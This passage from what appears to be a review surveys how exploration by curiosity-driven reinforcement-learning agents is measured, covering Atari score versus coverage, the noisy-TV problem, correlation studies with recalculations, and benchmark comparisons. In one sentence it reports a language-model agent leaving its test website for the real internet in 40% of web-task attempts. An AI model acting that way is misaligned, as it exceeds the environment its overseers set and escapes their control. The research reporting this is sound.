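The first formula is a weighted measure of coverage. The second adds up visits, so ten visits to one cell count as much as one visit to each of ten equally valuable cells. Most real games award points of both kinds. Even under the first formula, the score can understate exploration if most of the weights are zero, because an agent can then visit many cells without scoring.

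### Points repeat but novelty runs out

In Bank Heist, sources of points reappear. Police cars come back over time, banks come back when the player destroys police cars, and each robbery in the same city makes the score grow faster. Jarrett and colleagues trained one version of their agent on curiosity alone and another on curiosity and points together. After 1.2 million training steps, the agent trained on both was earning almost 20,000 points, while the curiosity-only agent was earning about 2,000. The curiosity-only agent overtook the other later in training.

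Jarrett and colleagues think the second agent stayed in each city to rob more banks, which increased its risk of being caught or running out of fuel. The curiosity-only agent did just enough to survive and then drove on to a new city, where there were more points to collect. They consider this explanation plausible and expect the agent trained on points to win in the end. If they are right, comparing scores early in training would have favoured the agent that explored less.

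The opposite problem arises when an agent finds a source of points and then stops pursuing it, as happened with the RND agents that Burda and colleagues trained on Montezuma's Revenge without extrinsic reward. In the best setting, one of the five runs found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Four of the runs reached a best score of 6,700 points, above the paper's human average of 4,753. The agents did not sustain these scores once interacting with the same objects became repetitive.

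The two measures also cover different periods. The number of rooms found is a total for the whole training run, so it can't fall, while the mean score reflects only the agent's current behavior. If agent X had no reason to revisit the cells after its tenth episode and stayed at the corridor entrance, its score would fall from 20 to 0, but its total of cells visited would remain 20.

Jarrett and colleagues saw a drop like this in a small maze with four checkpoints. The RND agent reached all four, then suddenly stopped visiting them because nothing in the maze was new enough to earn it a reward. The researchers counted how many checkpoints the agent touched in each episode. Even a coverage measure that resets every episode can therefore make a thorough explorer look poor.

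### Novelty away from the points

In Pong, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent, which ends the rally. The curious agent prolonged its rallies instead. It evidently became more skilled at returning the ball, but returning the ball earns no points.

Burda and colleagues noticed a similar habit in RND agents trained on both points and novelty. Once such an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and suggested that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen few of them. The score doesn't reflect this behavior, and it is debatable whether it should, since an agent that keeps jumping over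 the same skull is probably not learning much about the fortress.

In another experiment, Burda and colleagues found that agents could explore more without scoring higher. They compared two ways of adding the RND bonus to the points in Montezuma's Revenge. One group of agents counted the bonus only up to the end of each game, and the other counted it across games. The second group found more rooms, but the two groups had similar mean scores. The extra rooms may have contained few points that the agents could collect, or the agents may have visited them too rarely to affect the average.

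### Points without exploration

An agent can also earn points without looking for anything new. Agent Y does so in the corridor, and so does the Tennis policy that scores best by doing nothing. The RND paper has less obvious cases. It tested three agents that trained on the game's points in six hard exploration games. One had no exploration bonus, another had a bonus from a forward model's prediction error, and the third had the RND bonus.

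| Game | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In Venture, the agent without a bonus scored nothing, and both kinds of curiosity raised the score a lot. In Gravitar, the RND agent did not consistently beat the agent without a bonus, which did slightly better than the average human. In Solaris, the three agents scored about the same. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the bonus failed to increase exploration in Gravitar and Solaris, or increased it without earning more points.

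### When randomness traps the agent

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored fewer points with the forward-model bonus than with no bonus. The low score accurately reflects the agent's exploration, which was poor because the agent had found a source of surprise that never ran out.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give an exact account of how this happens. They consider an agent whose predictions make the best possible use of its experience. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has observed and done before it sees the state $s_t$, and let $\theta$ stand for the unknown rules of its environment. The expected surprisal is then

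$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big] = I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t,\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the information gain, or how much the agent can expect to learn about the rules from the new state. It shrinks as the agent learns. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the rules perfectly, so further experience does not reduce it.

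For example, suppose a television jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels whenever the agent presses a button. An agent that knows this still receives $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of surprise per press. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever earns a discounted total of $5/(1-0.99) = 500$ bits. If a new room offers 100 bits of surprise once and nothing afterwards, the agent earns more by staying at the television, even though it has nothing left to learn there. An agent rewarded for squared prediction error has the same problem, because its expected error can't fall below the variance of the next observation.

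Burda and colleagues built a version of this thought experiment, known as the noisy-TV problem, for the large-scale study. They put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, though some agents learned to reach the last room consistently after long training. The reward for reaching the last room is a good measure of exploration in this maze, because an agent that stays at the television does not collect it.

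Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their 2018 experiments with ordinary games. It appeared in the RND paper, where they used sticky actions, which means the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. An agent near the edge of a room therefore can't know whether its next step will take it into the next room or leave it where it is. The whole screen changes between rooms, so the prediction error is large, and practice does not reduce it. The agent with the forward-model bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and it behaved similarly in Private Eye and Pitfall!. Its low score in Private Eye reflects this behavior. In Pitfall!, no agent found any positive reward, so the trapped agent's score of 0 looks no worse than RND's −3.

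A trap can even produce a high score if it is where the points are. Suppose cell 2 of the corridor has a screen that shows a new random picture whenever the agent steps in. An agent that seeks prediction error will then behave like agent Y. With one coin in every cell, it gets 2 of 20 possible points, which fairly reflects how little it explores. It gets the maximum of 20 if the single reappearing coin is in cell 2.

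RND is only partly protected from chance events. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) added a panel of random blocks beside the picture in Montezuma's Revenge and changed the blocks each time the agent chose to do nothing. The RND agent kept choosing to do nothing because there were too many new patterns for its predictor to learn, and its score stayed flat.

### The sticky-actions test

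Guo and colleagues' own method, BYOL-Explore, coped with the random panel. Its world model predicts features of future observations, which are produced by a slowly updated copy of its own network. This lets it ignore details that don't help prediction, such as the random blocks. In the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, without sticky actions or extrinsic reward, the agent found more than 20 rooms on average, compared with 17 in the best published RND results. But Guo and colleagues warned that they had not designed the method to fully handle randomness, such as that from sticky actions.

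Jarrett and colleagues tried to fix this with a modified version called BYOL-Hindsight. They explain the idea with a bet on a die. Someone bets on a six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but if they know the rules, it makes sense once they learn that the die showed another number. An outcome that still makes no sense in hindsight indicates a gap in their knowledge.

The method puts this into practice in two steps. After each transition, one network looks at the state $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and the outcome $x_{t+1}$, and produces a list of numbers $z_{t+1}$ that is meant to contain only the chance part of what happened. A second network $f$ then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and $z_{t+1}$. For a single transition, the ideal form of the reward is

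$$i_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\big\rVert^2 + \log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term, the reconstruction error, can fall to zero even for a random event, because $z_{t+1}$ supplies the missing information. The second term, averaged over transitions, measures how much $z_{t+1}$ depends on the state and the action. Without it, the first network could copy the entire outcome into $z_{t+1}$, and the agent would never receive a reward. In practice, the system approximates this term. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the expected reward falls to zero once both networks have learned all they can, provided they can represent the environment.

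When both agents trained on intrinsic reward alone in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore stalled almost immediately, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, both explored equally well, so the change in BYOL-Hindsight had not made the agent worse in a predictable game. With sticky actions, the scores led to the same conclusion as the room counts, and BYOL-Explore's low score correctly indicated that it had not explored.

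The two measures agreed much less on the size of the effect. Jarrett and colleagues note that sticky actions reduced the number of rooms BYOL-Hindsight found by about 25%, but reduced its score by about 75%. They attribute this difference to sticky actions also making the game harder to play. An agent that doesn't fully control its movements dies more often, so it spends most of its time in the early rooms even if it occasionally reaches later ones. The drop in score therefore reflected a large loss of control as well as a modest loss of exploration.

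### Recent work on curiosity under randomness

The noisy-TV problem is still unsolved in general. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes it as a well-known difficulty for agents that seek surprise, and traces a shift towards rewarding "what the agent is coming to understand". An agent rewarded this way earns reward when its predictions improve. Noise gives it no lasting reward, because the agent doesn't get better at predicting it.

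In Hou and colleagues' method, a second network estimates how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update, and the agent receives the difference between that estimate and the model's current error as its reward. Hou and colleagues tested several intrinsic rewards in a simulated task with a car in a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers.

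| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Of the three, prediction error gave the best coverage without noise and the worst with it. Hou and colleagues measured coverage directly, so we can tell that the noise reduced exploration and not just the agent's ability to collect rewards.

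They also added noise to several Atari games by replacing the screen with a random photograph whenever the agent did nothing. In these games, the agents trained on points as well as curiosity. The agent that had scored highest in the normal version of Space Invaders lost its entire score when the noise was added, while the learning-progress agent lost 3.9%. Comparing an agent with itself makes game score more informative, because only the noise changes, not the rules or the position of the points. Part of the drop could still come from the game being harder to play with missing screens.

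Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, take a different approach and estimate how much of the error is impossible to remove. A network called the critic learns to predict how large the error on a transition remains after the world model has trained on it. The reward is the current error minus this estimate:

$$i_t = e_t - \hat e_t.$$

For an event that the agent can learn to predict, $\hat e_t$ is small and the reward is high at first. For pure noise, the two numbers become nearly equal and the reward approaches zero. The critic can learn this fairly quickly because it only has to judge how hard an event is to predict, not what will happen. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a grid world with both kinds of event, where it produced a more accurate world model than rewards based on raw prediction error, visit counts or RND. They graded the agents by the accuracy of their world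 models, so the result does not depend on where a designer placed points.

Such corrections can only be so exact. Elmoznino and colleagues studied rewards calculated from the predictions of a sequence model, a network that adapts to a new environment by using the record of what has happened there so far. They proved that no reward based on a finite number of these predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their results were better for problems where an action's outcome does not depend on the current state, but in a video game it nearly always does.

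The best kind of intrinsic reward may also depend on how random the environment is. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) trained agents on intrinsic rewards alone and then tested how well they generalised. Rewards for novelty and information gain worked best in deterministic environments. Rewards for empowerment, an agent's influence over what happens next, worked better where walls or obstacles moved at random. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either one alone. A ranking of curious agents in a predictable Atari game may therefore change when the same game uses sticky actions, even if it still awards points in the same places.

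## How strongly score and exploration correlate across agents

Matusch and colleagues measured reward and the variety of what the agent saw for seven agents in three Atari games and a Minecraft task. Across all of them, the two measures had a correlation of 0.54. This figure averages games where the correlation is strong with games where it is close to zero. In the latter, the little correlation there is comes from an agent that never does anything.

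### Seven agents in four games

The Atari games were Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fends off sharks and other submarines, and brings divers to the surface. The Minecraft task, Treechop, gives the agent an axe in a three-dimensional world of blocks and rewards it for collecting wood.

Two of the agents did not learn. One acted at random, and the other, a no-op agent, always did nothing. A third used PPO to learn from the game's points alone. The other four were ICM and RND, each trained once on intrinsic reward alone and once on intrinsic reward and points together. Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game, with sticky actions. Minecraft runs more slowly, so the researchers ran each agent for only 12 million frames there and left out both versions of ICM. In total, there were 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion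 time steps.

Researchers usually compare intrinsic rewards by training a new agent on each one. Matusch and colleagues instead recorded everything their agents saw and did, then calculated each measure from the recordings. Each pairing of agent and environment has one value per measure, covering the agent's whole lifetime.

The reported reward is the average per time step, not the total over an episode, so it leaves out much of what an agent earns by staying alive.

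### Turning screens into counts

The measures all depend on counting how often an agent saw the same thing, so Matusch and colleagues first simplified the screens. They turned each grey, shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels and reduced the brightness of each pixel to one of four levels. The cut-offs between levels were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the values that pixel took across all agents in the game. The resulting images are coarse but still show roughly where the ball, the fish or the skull is.

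Let $N_{ijk}$ be the number of times an agent saw image $i$, took action $j$ and then saw image $k$. Dividing by the total number of transitions turns these counts into probabilities, and adding up the probabilities for image $i$ gives $p_i$, the share of its time that the agent spent looking at that image. *Input entropy* is then

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

It is zero for an agent that only sees one image and $\ln n$ for an agent that divides its time evenly among $n$ images.

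*Information gain* measures how far the agent's experience narrows down the rules of the game. For each image and action, the calculation starts from a belief that any image could come next. The belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities, with a weight of 1 on every possible next image. Each next image that the agent actually encounters gets an extra weight of 1. The total gain is the drop in entropy from the starting beliefs to the final ones:

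$$I = \sum_{i,j}\Big( H\big[\mathrm{Dir}(1)\big] - H\big[\mathrm{Dir}(1+\operatorname{sign}(N_{ij}))\big]\Big).$$

Here $N_{ij}$ lists how many times each image followed image $i$ and action $j$, and the sign function turns every count above zero into 1, so seeing the same transition again adds nothing. Matusch and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the games are nearly deterministic, since more than 80% of the combinations of image and action in their data led to only one next image.

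*Empowerment* compares how hard it is to guess the agent's action $a$ from the current image $x$ with how hard it is once the next image $x'$ is known as well:

$$E = H[a \mid x] - H[a \mid x, x'].$$

Empowerment is high when the agent varies its actions and each action has a recognisable effect on the screen. An agent that always responds to a given image with the same action has zero empowerment, however much that action achieves. The measure also covers only effects one step ahead. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment of the seven agents.

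The last measure, *human similarity*, compares the agent with recordings of people playing the same game, about 250,000 frames per Atari game and 460,000 for Minecraft. If $A$ is the set of distinct images the agent saw and $H$ the set the people saw, the similarity is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$S = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}.$$

This ratio is known as the Jaccard index.

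### The published correlations

Matusch and colleagues measured correlation with Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. They found the following over all 26 pairings.

| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
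| Human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

With a correlation of 0.54, a linear fit on input entropy accounts for about 29% of the variation in reward ($0.54^2 \approx 0.29$). The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.77, but it assumes that the pairings are independent. Five of the seven agents use the same learning algorithm, so the real uncertainty is greater. The figure for information gain adds little independent support, because information gain and input entropy correlate at 0.95.

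The correlations with reward look very different game by game.

| Game | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The pooled figure turns out to be the average of the four games, weighted by the number of agents in each:

$$\frac{7(0.85) + 7(0.28) + 7(0.19) + 5(0.98)}{26} \approx 0.54.$$

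When values are put on a common scale within each game before pooling, the pooled correlation depends on which games are included. The pooled correlation between reward and input entropy is 0.54, but none of the four games has a correlation near that value. A study with two more games like Breakout, where hitting bricks both earns points and changes the picture, would have reported a higher correlation. The other pooled correlations also depend on the choice of games.

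### Leaving out the agent that does nothing

Matusch and colleagues warn that the correlations for single games rest on seven agents or fewer and are only exploratory. Their appendix lists the values for every agent, so readers can check how much the correlations depend on any one agent. In the table below, "both" means intrinsic reward and points.

| Agent | Breakout: reward | Breakout: entropy | Seaquest: reward | Seaquest: entropy | Montezuma: reward | Montezuma: entropy |
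|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.70 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Random | 0.007 | 7.93 | 0.155 | 12.42 | 0.0003 | 7.18 |
| ICM, intrinsic only | 0.070 | 16.22 | 0.179 | 16.66 | 0.0000 | 7.91 |
| RND, intrinsic only | 0.079 | 16.00 | 0.142 | 17.00 | 0.216 | 8.44 |
| PPO, points only | 0.058 | 15.07 | 0.764 | 12.68 | 0.0003 | 7.18 |
| ICM, both | 0.130 | 16.64 | 1.738 | 14.62 | 1.062 | 7.11 |
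| RND, both | 0.074 | 15.00 | 1.099 | 15.74 | 4.237 | 7.49 |

The recalculation that follows is this text's own and does not appear in the paper. Pearson's $r$ for reward $R$ and entropy $C$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum (R-\bar R)(C-\bar C)}{\sqrt{\sum (R-\bar R)^2 \,\sum (C-\bar C)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages over the agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average reward is 0.788 and the average entropy 6.745. The top of the fraction comes to 3.93 and the bottom to 20.62, so $r$ is 0.19, as published. The no-op agent is below average on both counts, by 0.788 and 4.844, and the product of those two gaps is 3.82. It supplies nearly all of the 3.93, and the other six agents together supply about 0.11.

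Without the no-op agent, the averages rise to 0.919 and 7.552. The numerator becomes −0.52 and the denominator 4.44, so $r$ is −0.12. The same steps for the other two Atari games give these results.

| Game | All seven agents | Without the no-op agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 |

With only six agents, the usual 95% interval for an $r$ of −0.12 runs from about −0.85 to 0.77, so the negative correlations are not evidence that exploring lowers the score. The recalculation does show that the weak positive correlations in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge came from including an agent that does not play. That agent ranks last on both score and any sensible measure of exploration, but the difference between it and RND is obvious without either.

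The correlation is more robust in Breakout, where it is still 0.72 when the random agent is excluded, leaving the five trained agents. The agent with the most varied experience, ICM trained on both rewards, also earned the most points.

The Minecraft rewards in the appendix are rounded too coarsely to recalculate the correlation of 0.98. The four agents that acted all earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, while the no-op agent earned nothing and had by far the lowest entropy. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the no-op agent and the other four. Matusch and colleagues attribute the low rewards to the short training.

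Score and exploration can diverge widely in individual agents. In Seaquest, RND trained on intrinsic reward alone had the highest entropy of any agent but earned fewer points per step than random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, ICM trained on intrinsic reward alone had the second-highest entropy, but its game reward rounds to zero. Training RND on points as well as intrinsic reward in Montezuma's Revenge multiplied its game reward by almost 20 but lowered its entropy.

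### Choices that change the result

The correlation for information gain depends heavily on how it is calculated. Matusch and colleagues tried four versions.

| Version of information gain | Correlation with reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs updated once per distinct transition | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Beliefs updated at every repetition | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Logarithm of transition counts | 0.55 | 0.84 |
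| Square root of transition counts | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The textbook method, which updates a belief at every repetition, reverses the sign of both correlations. A nearly deterministic game is a good reason to prefer the other versions, since an agent that has seen a door open once learns little from seeing it again. But Matusch and colleagues also write that they found counting distinct transitions "more effective" in practice, and their evidence is how well each version correlates with reward and human similarity. If those correlations influenced the choice of version, they are weaker evidence that information gain and reward agree.

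The correlation between reward and the researchers' chosen version of information gain also depends on how they converted the screens. It fell from 0.49 to 0.35 when they set the brightness cut-offs separately for each agent. They did not tune the 8 by 8 grid or the four brightness levels, and they take this as a sign that the method is not sensitive to them, but leaving a setting alone doesn't show that changing it would make no difference. They also do not mention masking the score display, so changing digits may have made some screens count as new just because the agent had earned points.

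In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, above RND. It moved the camera at random, and each new angle made a new image. An agent can turn the camera without taking a step, so high values may reflect looking around more than exploring. Matusch and colleagues suggest that grouping images by meaning would lower the random agent's information gain.

The choice of agents also affects the result, because most of them trained on something close to one of the quantities being compared. RND and ICM seek unfamiliar or unpredictable images, which tends to raise input entropy, and three of the seven agents trained on points. The correlation would probably be stronger with more agents that pursue both quantities and weaker with more that pursue only one, even on the same games. Each pairing also comes from a single training run, and results for the same method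 can vary greatly between runs.

### Similarity to human play as a yardstick

Matusch and colleagues mainly conclude that typical game rewards may be an insufficient proxy for how people play, and they recommend intrinsic objectives over game rewards for designing agents that behave like human players. In their results, input entropy and information gain correlate with similarity to human play at 0.89 and 0.79, while reward correlates at only 0.67. On their view, a researcher without a trustworthy score could use input entropy to grade an agent.

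The Jaccard index measures only whether the agent and the people saw the same images. The study also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how two probability distributions are spread. With this measure, the correlation between human similarity and reward drops from 0.67 to 0.26, while the correlation between human similarity and input entropy drops only from 0.89 to 0.77. Input entropy's advantage over reward grows, but the size of the correlation with reward depends on how similarity to human play is measured.

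The no-op agent also affects the comparison with human similarity. In the recalculated figures below, the arrow shows the change when that agent is left out.

| Game | Input entropy and human similarity | Reward and human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 → 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.96 |
| Average | 0.89 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.57 |

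Across all seven agents, input entropy correlates with human similarity much more strongly than reward does. Among the six agents that act, its correlation is slightly weaker than reward's on average. The Atari games therefore don't firmly support the paper's main conclusion. They also don't show that reward is the better guide, because the 0.96 correlation in Montezuma's Revenge depends heavily on one agent, RND trained on both rewards, which had by far the most points and the most images in common with people. Matusch and colleagues have released their dataset and code, so others could repeat the check with the alternative measure and more agents.

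Human similarity is also an awkward measure of exploration because it falls when an agent sees images that the people didn't. Suppose the people in a recording saw 100 different images. An agent that saw only 50 of them has a similarity of 50/100, or 0.5. An agent that saw all 100 and 900 others has a similarity of 100/1,000, or 0.1, although it explored far more. The Atari agents had 400 times as many frames as the people, and none had a similarity above 0.035.

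Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received, so the players' goals are unclear. If the players were trying for a high score, an agent's similarity to them would partly reflect score-seeking, making it a poor independent check on the score.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several measures of how similar two styles of play are, using 140 styles from 20 agents in each of seven Atari games. A measure called Playstyle Similarity identified styles more accurately than the others, which included a version of the Jaccard index. It passed 90% accuracy with only 512 observation-action pairs.

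Matusch and colleagues compared only images, because the people had played without sticky actions. Studies of the behavior itself support their conclusion that reward alone does not make agents play like people. *Stack more levels* (2026) compared Super Mario agents with 95 recordings of human play. The agents trained with PPO on designed rewards performed well, but they almost never chose the exact action the human player had chosen. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), 19 people compared agents with human demonstrations in tasks such as handling a pen. In the Door task, they almost never judged a standard reward-trained agent's behavior to be more human than the demonstration. Neither result shows that an agent seeking input entropy would look more human.

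### People exploring without a score

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* reports a cleaner test, because its players had no goal and saw no score. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The study measured their progress by a hidden list of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

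In the version published in November 2026, adults who made more progress also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, progress correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. The researchers suggest that a child can gain a lot of information, as they measure it, by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. The 2025 preprint found no significant correlation with information gain in either group. With about 25 people per group, a result like this can evidently change between analyses.

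These correlations need qualifying because a designer wrote the list of achievements, which makes it resemble a score that the players could not see. But the list counts each discovery only once per episode, like the corridor with one coin in every cell, and a score of that kind should follow exploration fairly well.

The study also measured entropy over meaningful states, such as what the player is facing and carrying, ignoring details like the exact position of a tree. APT, an agent rewarded for entropy, had the lowest entropy of the three kinds of trained agent on this measure, probably because its reward was based on the raw details of the game. Training an agent to increase one measure of entropy therefore does not guarantee a high value on another.

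Entropy rose quickly at the start of play and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The correlation between progress and entropy may therefore depend on when researchers measure them, because entropy no longer separates players well late in the game.

In *Little Alchemy 2*, the score is the number of elements a player discovers. The player combines elements such as water and fire to make new ones, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared 29,493 human players with four language models released in 2024. People found 42 elements on average within 500 attempts. Three of the models found between 9 and 35, and OpenAI's o1 found 177.

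The researchers then estimated how strongly each player favoured elements it had seldom used and elements likely to open up many new combinations, the second of which they treat as empowerment. People favoured both. The three weaker models relied mostly on seldom-used elements, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. So even when the score counts discoveries, players who try unfamiliar things don't necessarily score well.

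### Variety and success in later agent studies

Input entropy does worse in recent work on artificial agents. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) trained agents without extrinsic reward in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. For six kinds of agent, they compared how evenly the agent spread its visits over the grid cells in each episode with how often it happened to complete the task. They used three tasks, each with and without a source of random noise.

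Entropy did not predict success. E3B, an agent rewarded for novelty within the current episode, had the highest or nearly the highest entropy in five of the six settings and was among the least successful in all of them. APT's high entropy coincided with success in only one setting, a maze without noise where the agent had to reach many scattered objects. When noise was added to that maze, APT still had the highest entropy but almost never succeeded. The researchers counted grid cells, so turning a camera could not have inflated entropy the way it may have in Minecraft.

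The researchers' own agent was the most successful in five of the six settings. Its reward is an estimate of how much each step would teach it beyond what it has already learned, including from earlier steps in the same planned sequence. They conclude that reducing uncertainty about how the environment works predicted success better than broad coverage did. The evidence for this is less direct than that against entropy, because they did not measure the information each agent gained and correlate it with success.

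Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, made a comparison similar to that of Matusch and colleagues, but with language models that browse websites and use software tools. These agents had tasks to complete, so they were not pure exploration agents. The researchers estimated empowerment from the record of each agent's actions and their later effects, without using the reward. They then compared it with measures of variety using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the agents.

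| Measure | Correlation with reward, web browsing | Correlation with reward, tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Measures of variety | −0.04 to 0.16 | −0.71 for entropy of visited states |

In the tool-use tasks, more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls, so ranking the models by variety put the less capable ones ahead. Empowerment did better overall but also failed in some tasks. In one set of web tasks, a model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In the retail half of the tool-use tasks, where every model almost always failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages.

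Correlations within individual sets of web tasks varied as widely as those within individual Atari games. They were between 0.83 and 0.94 in three sets, but the relationship was flat in the fourth. The tool-use figures come from only three models in two sets of tasks, so they are no more reliable than the correlations for a single Atari game.

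## What happens when exploration methods are ranked by score

Most researchers test a new intrinsic reward by adding it to the game's points as an exploration bonus, then rank the trained agent against others by final score. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) is an early example. It added a bonus for prediction error to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and tested the result on 14 Atari games.

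The main baseline was the same algorithm with *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes the action it rates highest except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. The bonus sped up learning overall but lowered the score in Q\*bert, where the predictor could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the environment and gave almost every state the same bonus.

Ranking agents by score isolates the effect of the exploration bonus only if the agents are otherwise alike. By 2019, published agents used different learning algorithms and very different amounts of play. The best-known RND result on Montezuma's Revenge took 1.97 billion frames, while the original pseudo-count result took 100 million.

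### A test with one learning algorithm

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared exploration bonuses using the same learner and the same number of frames, 200 million. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020, extended the test to 60 games.

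The researchers used Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines several improvements, and kept its settings fixed. They used sticky actions and averaged five runs. They tested ICM, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts, which use different models (CTS and PixelCNN) to estimate how familiar a screen is. They also tested NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the agent's network instead of a bonus to its reward. Following common practice, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings on the other games.

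The table shows the final scores in the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hard exploration games with sparse rewards.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
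| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, exploration bonuses clearly helped, although RND did little better than the older CTS pseudo-counts. The ranking did not hold in the other six games. Epsilon-greedy exploration was competitive in most of them and beat every other method in Gravitar.

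The bonuses did no better across the full set. Based on the final scores in the appendix, RND beat epsilon-greedy in 25 of the 60 games, PixelCNN in 24, ICM in 22 and CTS in 18. NoisyNets had the lowest score of the five alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge but beat epsilon-greedy in 44 games. Many of these differences are small, but some are large. In Chopper Command, an easy exploration game, RND scored 2,675 and epsilon-greedy 12,578. CTS beat epsilon-greedy in Seaquest by 27,028 points to 16,045.

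A novelty bonus can lower the score because it changes the agent's objective. The policy that maximises points plus novelty is generally not the one that maximises points, and this difference lowers the score most where points are easy to find without the bonus.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Newer comparisons with a shared learner show much the same pattern. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) implements eight intrinsic rewards in one library and tests seven of them on five Atari games. It uses PPO with fixed settings, 25 million steps, sticky actions and three runs per method.

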